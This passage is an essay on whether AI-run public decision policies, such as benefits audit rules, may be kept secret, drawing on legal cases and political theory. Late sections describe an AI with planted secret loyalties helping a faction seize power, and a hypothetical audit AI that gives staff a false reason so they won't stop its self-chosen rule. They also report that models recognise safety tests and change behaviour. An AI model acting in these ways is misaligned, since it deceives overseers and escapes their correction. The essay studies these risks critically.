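A more capable AI may also have less need for secrecy, because it should be better at designing rules that work when everyone knows them and at explaining its reasons honestly. It could claim Sidgwick's exception only if it had looked for an open policy and found none nearly as good.

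A policy is also harder to keep secret when it is applied many times. The general in de Lazari-Radek and Singer's example keeps one secret about one soldier, and they admit that a surgeon who kept killing patients would probably be found out. An AI might apply the same secret policy to thousands of people. If each case has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 cases comes out is about 63%. Because the same policy decided every case, people who learned about one would have reason to doubt every other decision the AI had made.

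## Secret rules and the ability to contest a decision

The publicity test is a way to judge whether a policy is just, but even a just policy leads to some mistaken decisions. People harmed by these mistakes need *contestability*, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected.

### What a challenge requires

Suppose the benefits agency stops a claimant's payments because its records credit her with wages that belong to another woman with the same name. To get the payments back, she has to know that the agency made a decision, and why. She has to see the wage record to point out that she never worked for that employer, and she has to know what rule the agency applied to the record to tell whether the mistake matters. She also needs someone with the power to restart her payments to listen to her.

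Hiding different parts of a policy takes away different parts of her case.

| What the agency hides | What the claimant can no longer do |
|---|---|
| That an AI is involved | Suspect a fault in the system, or ask how it works |
| Its objective | Argue that the AI pursues the wrong aim |
| Its social model | Argue that a generalisation about people like her is false, or doesn't fit her |
| The rule | Check that the AI applied it correctly, or object to a fact it counts |
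| The threshold | Show that an error changed the result |
| The outcome of a random draw | Nothing, once the draw is over and if she can check that it was fair |

She needs to know the threshold, which is easy to overlook. If the AI gave her a score of 74 and the wrong wages account for 6 of those points, the error changed the result only if the threshold is above 68. Without that number, she can prove there was a mistake and still not know whether it changed the result.

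An agency's rule doesn't include the data about each claimant, so the agency can keep the whole rule secret and still show each claimant her own records, which will often be enough to expose a mistake. It can also appoint someone to review decisions, but that person needs to know more than the claimant does. A reviewer who sees only the final score can confirm that the AI produced it, but not that it is right.

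She can also win her case without learning why the AI picked her claim for an audit, because what the agency owes her depends on the rule about earnings. The audit rule determines only which claims the staff review. Its secrecy matters to her if the audit itself harms her, or if the agency treats a high score as evidence against her.

### Secret law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller told the story of a king called Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex writes a code and decides cases by it but keeps it secret, and his subjects resent being judged by rules they cannot know. Fuller concluded that a government must publish its rules, and that one which completely fails to do so has no legal system. Among his other requirements were that rules be clear and that officials follow them.

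Fuller thought governments should publish laws even though most people never read them. Some people do, and others follow their example. Publication also lets people criticise the law. If outsiders can't read a law, they can't tell whether officials are disregarding it. This last reason would apply to the audit AI even if no claimant ever read its policy.

Published rules also help people plan. Suppose a claimant's employer offers her extra shifts in December. If she knows she loses 55p of benefit for each extra pound she earns, she can work out whether the shifts are worth it. If irregular earnings also tend to trigger an audit that delays her January payment by three weeks, she needs to know that too, because the delay may leave her unable to pay her rent.

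Some democracies still have secret law. Since the 1970s, US laws on defence and intelligence have usually come with classified additions, and a special court has issued secret opinions on what the surveillance laws allow. The legal scholar Dakota Rudesill argued in 2015 that this conflicts with self-government as well as the rule of law, since citizens can't vote to change rules they don't know about. He proposed that public law should always override secret law, and that the government should announce when it creates secret law and give it an expiry date.

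A secret interpretation of a public rule can do as much harm as a secret rule. Suppose the law requires couples to claim benefits jointly, and the AI treats two people as a couple if they share an address and one regularly sends the other money. Two flatmates who split the rent could read the whole law without learning that the agency regards them as a couple. Hiding the AI's definition amounts to secret law because the definition determines who loses money.

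### Rules for the public and rules for officials

The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen gave the best-known defence of keeping some legal rules from the public in *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984). He imagined a world of *acoustic separation*, in which the public and officials live in separate soundproof rooms, so each group can hear different rules. *Conduct rules* govern what the public does, and *decision rules* govern how officials judge what people have done.

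One of Dan-Cohen's examples is the defence of duress, which excuses a person who was threatened into committing a crime. If everyone knew about the defence, some people would give in to threats they could have resisted, but without it judges would have to punish people who couldn't reasonably have resisted. With acoustic separation, the public hears only that the crime is forbidden, while judges hear that they may excuse someone who acted under a terrible threat. In practice the separation is incomplete, since anyone can read a judgment, but he argued that the law often achieves part of the same effect.

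An audit AI's rule looks like a pure decision rule, because it tells a machine what to do and requires nothing of claimants. An AI could also keep decision rules more hidden from the public than human judges can, since it could apply a rule that none of the agency's staff have read.

But Dan-Cohen's defence is much weaker for secrets that leave people worse off than the public rules led them to expect. In the duress example, the secret is that judges can apply a softer rule than the public one. That never harms someone who obeys the public rule. A secret audit rule, however, can delay an honest claimant's payment even though she obeyed every rule she could read.

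People may also use a decision rule to guide what they do, whatever its author intended. The freelancers Rahman studied changed how they worked because of a score whose criteria they couldn't see. An operator who hides a rule because people would adapt to it accepts that they would use it to decide what to do.

Whether a rule can be kept secret depends mostly on what it decides. A rule about what people must do, or what the agency owes them, is a conduct rule even if only a computer applies it, and hiding it creates secret law. A rule about which claims staff should check is closer to a true decision rule, as long as the check is quick and a claimant who passes it loses nothing. If audits freeze payments for months, the audit rule determines in practice whether people can live on their benefits, and the case for publishing it becomes much stronger.

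### Checking a secret score

Courts have more often asked whether a person can check the result of a rule than whether people are entitled to know the whole rule, a question they have rarely considered.

From 2011 to 2015 the school district in Houston, Texas, rated many of its teachers with software from a private company, SAS. The software compared the progress of a teacher's pupils on standardised tests with the state average, and the district divided the result by its standard error. A teacher who scored below −2 went into the lowest of five bands. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it told some teachers it planned to dismiss them over low scores.

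According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS treated its program as a trade secret and refused to show it even to the school district, which did nothing to verify the scores. The teachers' expert witness had far more access to the code than any teacher and still couldn't reproduce the scores. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it because, it explained, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score.

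Under the US Constitution, a public employer that dismisses such teachers must explain why in enough detail for them to show any error. Judge Stephen Smith compared them with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had ruled for the controllers because their urine samples no longer existed, so they couldn't arrange their own tests. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because scientists agree on how to detect cocaine but not on how to measure good teaching.

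The judge didn't order SAS to reveal its program. He wrote that when a public body bases such decisions on secret algorithms that deny people due process, the proper remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets ...". A company can therefore keep its algorithm secret, but a public body may have to stop using it.

The ruling only allowed the teachers' claim to continue, and the district settled later that year. According to a statement published by the American Federation of Teachers, the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. The teachers lost their other claims, including one that the system was too vague to tell them how to improve their ratings. That claim is close to Fuller's complaint about Rex. Smith rejected it because the teachers knew they could lose their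 jobs over a low score and had been given a general account of how the scoring worked.

The year before, in *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court had accepted a score calculated by a secret method. Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and mentioned that a program called COMPAS rated him a high risk to the community. The company that made COMPAS wouldn't reveal how the program weighed the facts about him.

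The court upheld the sentence. Loomis could check his answers to the program's questions and the public records it used, and the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that support the sentence. Reports that include the score must warn judges that its weights are secret and that some studies have raised questions about whether such scores treat minority offenders fairly.

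The two courts differed partly over how much the score had influenced the decision. Houston's school district also argued that its scores were only one factor, but Smith didn't believe that a hearing officer was free to disregard the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher. That is a reason to doubt the safeguards in *Loomis*. A judge who is warned to be careful with a score can't work out how much to discount it without knowing how the program produced it. Loomis could correct a wrong answer about his past, but he couldn't argue that the program gave a right answer too much weight.

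### Rules that nobody explains to a court

The Hague District Court's 2020 ruling against SyRI went further than the Houston case, because a SyRI report only marked a person as worth investigating and didn't take away anyone's job or benefit. The court held that this alone could significantly affect someone's private life. It accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but held that the law had to balance that aim fairly against people's privacy.

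The court said that people could hardly defend themselves against a report they didn't know about, or check whether the state had used their data properly. The judges couldn't examine the risk model either, so they couldn't confirm that the system intruded on people no more than necessary. They left open whether other safeguards could make up for a secret model, but found the ones in the SyRI law inadequate, and the government didn't appeal. The ruling therefore doesn't forbid secret audit rules, but a government that wants to use them has to give the court some other basis for trusting them.

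In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that allowed public bodies to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. It did so because of the law's safeguards. A public body has to tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If the person appeals, the body can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

If a public body can't explain how an algorithm works without revealing protected secrets, it can't let the algorithm decide alone. These secrets include information whose disclosure would hamper crime prevention, which is the usual reason for hiding an anti-fraud rule. The Council added that officials must be able to explain to a person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the algorithm handled her case. They therefore can't leave such decisions entirely to an algorithm that revises its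 own rules without their control and approval.

The French restriction treats rules that are deliberately kept secret the same as rules that nobody can explain. This makes sense for a person who wants to contest a decision, since she gets no explanation either way. But the restriction covers only decisions that an algorithm makes alone, so an agency could keep its rule secret by having an official sign each decision, even if the official almost always agreed with the algorithm.

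### The European right to an explanation

The EU's main data protection law, the GDPR, gives people who face automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's highest court explained what that means in a dispute over an Austrian phone contract. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*. The phone company refused the customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which then failed to give her an adequate explanation.

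In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK could understand which of her data it had used and how. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow it, but telling her how much different data about her would have changed the result might be. The court based this on the purpose of the right to an explanation, which is to let people challenge the decision. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the consumer federation BEUC, argues that what an explanation contains should therefore depend on what the person needs in order to complain.

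The company had also relied on trade secrecy. Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would endanger a business secret. The EU court ruled that a country can't deny access as a general rule. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can still side with the company.

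The ruling applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, though the same court held in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The GDPR also allows countries to restrict people's rights by law when this is necessary and proportionate for aims such as preventing crime or protecting social security. A benefits agency may therefore be able to keep more from claimants than Dun & Bradstreet could keep from its customer.

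The EU's AI Act fills part of the gap with a right that also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. *Article 86* (AI Act Service Desk) lets a person ask whoever used the AI for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI must also be on the Act's list of high-risk systems, which includes credit scoring and systems public bodies use to decide who gets benefits. EU or national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right.

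Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how useful it is yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, did not change Article 86 or its starting date, but it postponed most of the Act's rules on listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, including the rules that classify a system as high-risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The regulation doesn't explain how Article 86 works in the meantime, so an operator could argue that none of the listed systems legally counts as high-risk yet.

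High-risk systems already in use before the new date generally stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. People may therefore wait years before they can rely on Article 86 against the systems that agencies use today. It is also doubtful that the article would cover an AI that only picks claims to audit. The list refers to systems that assess eligibility or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and an audit comes before those decisions.

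### The gaming objection

Governments often refuse to explain their systems on the grounds that people would game them. In 2020 the inspector of Britain's immigration system recommended that the Home Office publish as much as possible about a tool that helped it review visitor visa applications. The Home Office refused. It said that disclosure would help "unscrupulous parties to actively manipulate the immigration system" and would damage international relations, according to a Law Gazette article by Alexandra Sinclair of the Public Law Project, a legal charity.

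Campaigners brought a legal challenge alleging that the tool used applicants' nationality, and the Home Office suspended it that August before a court could hear the case. As a result, no judge ruled on whether the secrecy was justified. But secrecy isn't needed to stop applicants from gaming a rule about nationality, because they can't change their nationality to suit it. If the allegation was right, hiding that factor mainly delayed an argument about whether it should count.

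Sinclair accepts that some rules can be gamed but objects to blanket refusals to disclose them. Disclosing a rule is riskiest when it relies on facts that people report about themselves and nobody checks. An employer, for example, can reveal that it looks for good grades because it can ask the university to confirm them. Lenders often disclose the factors behind a credit score without the exact weights. The Department for Work and Pensions refused to disclose any of the factors in a system for detecting benefit fraud. The Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People had asked for them because the department had repeatedly investigated its members.

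The objection is stronger for signs that fraudsters can easily remove, such as repeated phone numbers. An agency that can show a court why a particular sign would stop working if it were public has a reason to hide that sign, but not the rest of the rule.

### Reasons for one decision at a time

An agency could tell each person the reasons for the decision about her and keep the full rule secret. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling lends some support to this approach. Those reasons would be enough for the claimant with another woman's wages on her record to contest the decision. She needs to know which employer reported the wages and how they affected her payments, but not how the AI scores anyone else.

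However, someone who collects enough small explanations can work out the rule. Suppose the AI uses 20 facts, and each letter names the one that counted most against the claimant. If each fact is equally likely to be named, a collector will need about 72 letters, on average, to see all 20. The letters would reveal which facts the AI uses but not their weights, though a fraudster could still make considerable use of the list. Research on copying models from their explanations suggests that if the letters also included how far each fact would have to change to reverse the decision, they would reveal much of the rest of the rule.

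This objection is serious when applied to explaining why the AI picked a claim for audit, but much weaker when applied to explaining why the agency stopped someone's payments. Letters about stopped payments would discuss earnings, rent and who lives in the household, which the published benefit rules already make relevant. A gang that collected thousands of these letters would mainly learn what is already in the law. The agency can therefore explain every decision that takes money from someone, while saying less about how it chooses claims to check.

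That division works only if the agency doesn't use the AI's score as evidence. If an official stops a payment partly because the score is high, the claimant is in the same position as the Houston teachers. The agency should then either let someone independent check the score for her or stop relying on it.

It also does little for an honest person whom the AI repeatedly picks for audit. She passes every time, so she has no decision to appeal, but each audit takes up her time and worries her. The agency could agree to explain its choice to anyone who passes two audits in a row. A gang could get the same explanation only by filing claims that survived two full checks, which would be hard with stolen identities. The agency would reveal some of its signs, but they would tend to be ones that repeatedly flag honest people, which it has good reason to stop using anyway.

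## Whether secrecy can be democratically authorised

An agency might answer all of these complaints by saying that the public agreed to the secrecy, though the public would be consenting to a rule it can't see. Voters elect a parliament, which passes a law letting the agency hide its audit rule, and voters who dislike the law can elect someone else. If that counts as consent, the affected people have given up any claim to see the rule, and the fifth premise holds.

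### Thompson's dilemma

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a dilemma in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). Citizens need to know about policies to hold officials to account for them, but some policies would work badly, or not at all, if they were public. With those policies, he wrote, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process".

Suppose Parliament wants to decide whether the audit AI's search for repeated phone numbers is fair to hostel residents. If it debates the search in public, gangs will change their numbers before the vote. It could instead tell the agency to stop the search, which would give up a good way of catching gangs, or leave the decision to the agency and lose control over it. Thompson looked for a compromise in which officials lift the secrecy just enough for citizens to hold them to account.

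Officials can keep a policy secret for a limited time or keep only part of it secret. In *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, Chinen (2009) points out that governments may release documents decades later, when it is too late to hold anyone accountable, and that limiting debate to general terms can leave out the facts that matter. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US government argued for war partly on classified evidence that Saddam Hussein's regime was developing weapons of mass destruction and had links to terrorists who had attacked the United States. Americans debated the war without being able to examine that evidence, and both claims turned out to be false.

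### Deciding in public what to keep secret

Thompson's main answer, which he also defended with the political theorist Amy Gutmann, is second-order publicity. The public decides what kinds of secrets officials may keep, and officials then keep particular secrets of those kinds. For example, a city can decide to use unmarked police cars without publishing their number plates.

Thompson holds that a secret is justified only if it helps citizens discuss the merits of a policy, and if they or their representatives can debate whether it does. Read strictly, the first condition would rule out keeping most signs of fraud secret, because that secrecy helps to catch gangs but does little for public debate. The second condition is easier to meet.

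*Deep Secrecy* (2010), by the legal scholar David Pozen, describes democratic authorisation of secrecy in three stages. People first decide how much openness to give up. Officials then act in secret, and people may not know whether they approve. Later, people find out what the officials did and judge it. A law that only permits secrecy covers just the first stage, so the public has to decide more than whether to allow secrecy.

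| What the decision should settle | In the audit example | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Who allows the secrecy | Parliament votes on it | The agency gives itself permission |
| Its scope | Signs of fraud that gangs could easily remove, but not the rules on what claimants are owed | "Fraud prevention" comes to cover the whole system |
| Its reasons | Gangs would remove these signs if they knew about them | Nobody can tell when the secrecy has stopped being useful |
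| An end date | The permission lapses after two years unless Parliament renews it | The secrecy continues because nobody reconsiders it |
| A reviewer | A judge can see the signs and order the agency to drop one | Nobody discovers that the agency has broken the terms |

SyRI met some of these requirements, since a public law limited the data it could use and the government gave its reason for the secrecy. But it had no effective reviewer, because the judges in The Hague couldn't examine the risk model. The DWP relies on a general exemption in a freedom of information law that Parliament passed in 2000, two decades before the department began to use its advances model. Parliament therefore authorised a broad category of secrets, but did not specifically decide to keep this model secret.

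Even a specific vote can authorise secrecy against the wishes of the people it affects most. If claimants make up 5% of the electorate, the other 95% can approve a secret rule that will never apply to them. Parliament could reduce this risk by giving claimants' representatives a say in the scope of the secrecy and in each renewal, though claimants would still be a minority.

As Chinen explains, Thompson acknowledged two kinds of policy that second-order publicity can't handle. In the first, the controversial part is a detail of the particular case, officials can't reveal it without defeating the policy, and the effects are irreversible. Parliament could debate secret signs of fraud in general without learning that one of them singles out hostels, and a later review couldn't restore the home a family lost when its payments stopped. In the second, even a general debate would defeat the policy.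 If Parliament openly debated whether the agency should pretend to audit 25% of claims while auditing 5%, it would expose the bluff.

For these cases, Thompson could suggest only that citizens rely on trusted representatives to review the policy in private, or that they debate it in general terms. He conceded that neither usually provides enough accountability. An agency that wants to bluff must therefore either act without democratic authority or give up the bluff.

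### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

A secret is *shallow* if people know that officials are hiding something, and *deep* if they have no idea that it exists. Pozen takes these terms from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele and treats them as two ends of a scale. A secret is deeper when fewer people know it exists, when those people have similar jobs and loyalties, when outsiders know less about what officials are hiding, and when outsiders take longer to find out.

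The DWP's redactions are fairly shallow, because the advances model's existence is public. If the department had never mentioned the model, freedom of information law would have been little help, because people have to describe the records they want. Courts have the same limitation, since a claimant can't challenge a policy she has never heard of.

Pozen argues that voters can authorise shallow secrets but not deep ones. An official who hides the details of a known programme can learn something about public opinion from how people react to what they do know. An official who hides the whole programme may sincerely believe that people would approve, but can't test this belief without making the secret shallower. Pozen also doubts that people can rationally consent to future actions they will have no idea about, and compares a vote to allow deep secrets to a vote to give up the right to vote.

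Pozen admits that how deep a secret is depends on how generally someone describes it. Everybody knows that benefits agencies look for fraud, so at that level nothing an agency does to find fraud is a deep secret. But many claimants would be astonished to learn that an agency had been buying their phone location records. A law that authorises secret "fraud prevention" doesn't show that anyone agreed to those purchases.

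In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska argues that necessity doesn't turn secret government into an exercise of democratic authority. An agency that would lose to fraud gangs without a secret must still ask for permission to keep it, though its need is a good reason for asking.

### Whether opacity itself undermines legitimacy

Some theorists would object to a hidden policy even if a parliament had voted for it. In *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (2022), Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari argue that efficiency and accuracy aren't enough to make official decisions legitimate. On the theory they use, decisions must also serve the democratic lawmaker's aims and rest on reasons that fit those aims and that the public can find out. These conditions are hard to meet with machine learning, which reaches results through statistical operations that may not correspond to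 any reason an official could give.

The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly holds that people must be able to know about and challenge governing power, according to MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*. He thinks those who design and run AI systems with such power owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether the system governs legitimately.

These arguments count more strongly against a system that nobody can explain than against one that its operator chooses not to explain. If the agency understands its rule and shows it to a committee of MPs, some of the public's representatives know the reasons. Whether that is enough depends on what "the public" means. The committee can judge whether the rule serves the law's aims, but a claimant who gets no reasons can't judge this for herself.

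In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), Gilad Abiri asks whether people will recognise an AI's power as rightful. He calls opacity a "legitimacy defect" because people who can't see the reasons for a decision have no basis for accepting it as justified, however accurate it is.

Abiri doesn't demand an explanation for every output. An operator can instead publish stable principles about what the system is for and what it will not do, send short letters explaining serious decisions, and let people request a review. The audit agency could do all this and still keep secret a few of the signs of fraud it looks for, so Abiri's view leaves room for a good deal of secrecy.

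Public recognition is an unreliable guide to what people are owed, though. Abiri cites research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, who found that putting a policy into legal form made people see it as more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts, and even when the policy was online censorship. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, warn against confusing legitimacy with public acceptance. Secrecy could increase acceptance, since people don't protest against rules they don't know about.

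Republican political philosophy offers an objection that doesn't depend on what people believe. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her life as he pleases, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because her comfort depends on his staying kind. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies this to AI and asks whether affected people can in practice challenge, review and override its decisions. A secret audit rule might be generous this year, but claimants with no control over it depend on the agency's goodwill, and may not notice if that changes.

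Hidden power can do harm before anyone misuses it, even by a utilitarian's standards. People who fear it may restrict their own lives, as those in Xinjiang did when they stopped saying anything of substance. But the republican objection applies only to power that nobody controls. If a court can strike out the secret rule and Parliament can withdraw its permission, the agency can't use the rule just as it pleases.

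A related argument starts from the source of a rule's authority. People generally ought to obey a law because of who made it, whether or not they agree with what it requires. Philosophers call this feature of authority content-independence, and *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* connects it to secret uses of power. If a rule gets its authority from its source, someone has to be able to establish that it came from there. This holds for a secretive agency's rules too, even though they can bind a claimant who would have voted against them. A public law that permits the secret, together with a reviewer who checks that the agency has kept to that law, could provide the evidence.

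### Secret ballots and closed meetings

Democracies already rely on some secrecy, such as secret ballots and private jury deliberations. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Universiteit Leiden, 2026) reports that the British government refused to release the minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq, saying that effective Cabinet government required confidentiality. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) treats secrecy and transparency as complementary practices in a democracy.

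Brian Kogelmann, who found that Williams's arguments do not rule out all secret official reasons, wants much more secrecy in politics. In his book *Secret Government*, which *Your Book Review* quotes at length, he proposes that legislators vote by secret ballot. Citizens would learn which bills passed and by how many votes, but not how their own representative voted. Much of the debate, especially in committees, would happen in private.

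Kogelmann argues that legislators face much the same incentives as ordinary voters. A landlord has little reason to bribe or threaten a tenant if he can't find out how she voted, and a lobbyist would have the same problem with a legislator who voted in secret. But voters couldn't punish a representative who broke a promise. Open votes and debates also let people of different religions and cultures check whether anyone is representing them. The Independent Institute's *Nobody wants to be perfectly transparent* weighs this benefit against the harms Kogelmann describes.

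His argument supports secret policies less than it might seem to, because his legislators would vote in secret on laws that everyone could read. The same reasoning would let the agency's staff discuss in private which signs of fraud to use, so that they could speak frankly without pressure, but it wouldn't justify hiding the rule they agreed on. The secret ballot also protects weaker people from stronger ones who might punish them for their votes, whereas a secret audit rule gives an agency an advantage over people who depend on it for their rent.

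### Whether good results are enough

Another defence of secrecy does not rely on consent. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen, whom Chinen cites, argued that even a non-democratic government can be legitimate if it responds to its citizens' interests. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, held that someone has legitimate authority over a person if following their directions would help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than relying on her own judgment would. For example, a claimant who wants to report her income correctly may be more likely to do so if she follows an AI's instructions than if she interprets the regulations herself. A very capable AI could meet Raz's test in many areas of life.

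In an example from Pozen, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hides the early signs of an outbreak to avoid a panic. Its scientists know better than anyone how the disease spreads, but they have no special expertise in deciding whether preventing panic matters more than letting people take their own precautions. By keeping the secret, they decide this for everyone. A more capable AI could predict the panic more accurately, but it would still have to weigh the panic against people's interest in choosing for themselves.

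A defence based on results also needs evidence of the results. The agency could publish how many honest claimants it audited, how long they waited and how much fraud it found, without revealing the signs of fraud it looks for. If it hides those figures too, it can't expect people to accept its authority on the grounds that the system works well.

### What changes with a very powerful AI

People who dislike a shop's secret pricing can go elsewhere, so those who stay have arguably accepted it. A benefits claimant who needs the money can't avoid the AI that decides her claim. If the same AI also decided who got loans, jobs and medical treatment, she couldn't escape its policy even by giving up her benefits. The more areas of life an AI controls, the less people's continued use of it shows that they accept its policy, and the more its authority has to come from an explicit public decision.

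A powerful AI could also influence the decision about whether its policy stays secret. Suppose Parliament authorises a secret policy for two years, and the AI that follows it also selects the news that voters read. Even if nobody had told it to protect itself, the AI could show voters few stories about people the policy had harmed, because such stories made readers stop using the service. Voters would then renew the permission based on information the policy had shaped. An end date is therefore a weak safeguard unless the permission excludes systems that affect elections, the press or the reviewer.

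When a private company runs an AI, the public may never have decided whether its policy can be kept secret. Abiri describes how social media companies have imitated public institutions by writing formal rules and offering appeals. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that reviews the company's content decisions and publishes reasons for its rulings. Such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but they don't justify its power over public debate. Trade secrecy law doesn't justify that power either, because a legislature can let companies hide their methods from competitors without agreeing to let them govern people by hidden rules.

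Abiri proposes "public constitutional AI", in which public bodies write the rules that the most consequential AI systems must follow. A legislature, regulator or other recognised body would adopt a document like Anthropic's constitution for Claude through a public procedure, publish its reasons and revise the document regularly. That body could also decide which instructions a company may keep secret. Abiri acknowledges that a model used worldwide would need different rules in different places, because few publics would accept a single global set of rules. A company would then need permission for the same secret in many countries, some of which might refuse.

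Hidden instructions could also serve a small group. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns about AI systems with *secret loyalties*, which appear to serve the institution that uses them but covertly advance the interests of a person or faction. The head of an AI company might plant such a loyalty in a model that helps to build later models. Those later models could carry the loyalty into government departments and armed forces, and eventually help the group seize power. The paper describes this as a danger and reports no known case.

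No electorate could authorise a secret loyalty, since its purpose is to take power away from the electorate. But secrecy that a parliament has properly authorised could make a secret loyalty harder to notice. If the agency may hide its instructions about fraud, an outsider who learns that the AI has hidden instructions can't tell whether they are the permitted ones. The law could make a secret loyalty harder to hide by requiring the agency to publish who may give the AI instructions, and by banning any hidden instruction that favours particular people or organisations.

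### Secrets an AI keeps from its operators

Suppose the audit AI notices that claims from one town contain unusually many errors. It starts auditing the town more heavily and gives the agency a false reason, because it predicts that staff would otherwise stop it. People in the town can't see the rule, just as they couldn't if the agency had ordered the secrecy. But Parliament gave its permission to the agency, and the agency never chose this rule or decided to keep it secret. No minister can defend the rule to Parliament, because no minister knows about it.

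This secret is as deep as one can be by Pozen's measures. The AI might reason that staff would approve if they understood the figures as well as it did. Officials sometimes reason the same way about the public, and Pozen's reply to them also applies to the AI, because it can't check whether staff would approve without telling them.

Parliament couldn't solve the problem in advance by letting the AI keep any secret it judged useful. Such a law would let the AI decide, without limits, what people may know, and neither Parliament nor any reviewer could check secrets that the AI had told nobody about.

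However, a public rule can allow an AI to keep particular kinds of information from its operators. The agency's AI might keep next month's random draw secret so that staff cannot leak it. It might also withhold a claimant's address from local staff if the claimant is hiding from a violent partner. In both cases people chose the secrecy, know what kind of information the AI is withholding and can change the rule.

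An AI may also follow a rule that nobody knows about because its makers can't trace its reasoning, even though it isn't concealing anything. Nobody authorised that rule either. But the agency can openly say that it doesn't fully understand the system, and Parliament can decide whether to let the agency use it anyway. Parliament can't make that choice about a rule that the AI has disguised.

Ordering disclosure may not be enough to uncover a disguised rule. Rost writes that the maker of COMPAS could reveal its method if a law required it, but that newer models can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. According to Rost, some recognise safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy, and even an evaluator with full access to a model's internal numbers and training records may be unable to predict how it will behave in use.

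If the agency discovered the AI's rule about the town, it could ask Parliament to let it keep using the rule in secret. Parliament might agree, but its approval would apply only to later audits. The agency would still owe a review to anyone who had lost money because of the earlier ones.

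## Partial disclosure and independent inspection

An agency can disclose some of its policy without publishing all of it. It can publish how often the AI makes mistakes, show the rule to inspectors, and release the signs of fraud it no longer looks for. This could keep gangs from learning the current signs while giving claimants some assurance that the rule is sound. How much assurance they get depends on who decides what stays secret and on whether inspectors can find out what they need to know.

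### Why operators shouldn't have the last word

In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) examine why operators hide their rules, whereas their earlier paper looked at the people who might game those rules. A principal-agent problem arises when one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who can't fully see what the agent does. A benefits agency acts for the public. Private lenders and employers also do to some extent, because laws against discrimination give them public duties. All of them know far more about their rules than the public does.

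An operator can use this advantage to build a worse rule than it should. Officials may get the blame if they release a defendant who commits another crime, but few people notice if they detain someone needlessly. If they design a risk score to protect themselves, they will detain too many people. The operator can then hide the rule so nobody finds out. Handing the decisions to an AI doesn't remove these incentives, since they also affect whoever designs or buys it. Amazon once built a hiring tool that disadvantaged women, probably because the company had trained it on its own biased hiring record.

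Operators also tend to undervalue what other people gain from openness. An applicant who knows why an agency refused her can correct a mistake or become eligible, but the agency then has one more person to pay. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that courts and regulators should treat an operator's claim that a rule must stay secret as rebuttable. The operator has to give reasons, and others can show that they are wrong. They accept that a secret rule is sometimes best for society, when a rule that people couldn't game would be too difficult or expensive to build, and they don't assume that operators are lying.

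### Uneven errors and the burden of proof

An outsider needs some evidence to judge an operator's reasons without seeing the rule. Cofone and Strandburg suggest the *error profile*, which shows how often the rule wrongly favours people in each group and how often it wrongly harms them.

An AI's overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 claims and gets about 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 10%. If 780 of the claims come from citizens and it gets 3% of those wrong, while 220 come from migrants and it gets 35% of those wrong, then migrants suffer 77 of the 100 errors. Even when two groups have equal error rates, the kinds of error can differ. COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case, was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but its mistakes about Black defendants were more often false predictions that they would reoffend,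 and its mistakes about white defendants were more often false predictions that they would not.

Cofone and Strandburg use the error profile to decide how much an operator has to explain.

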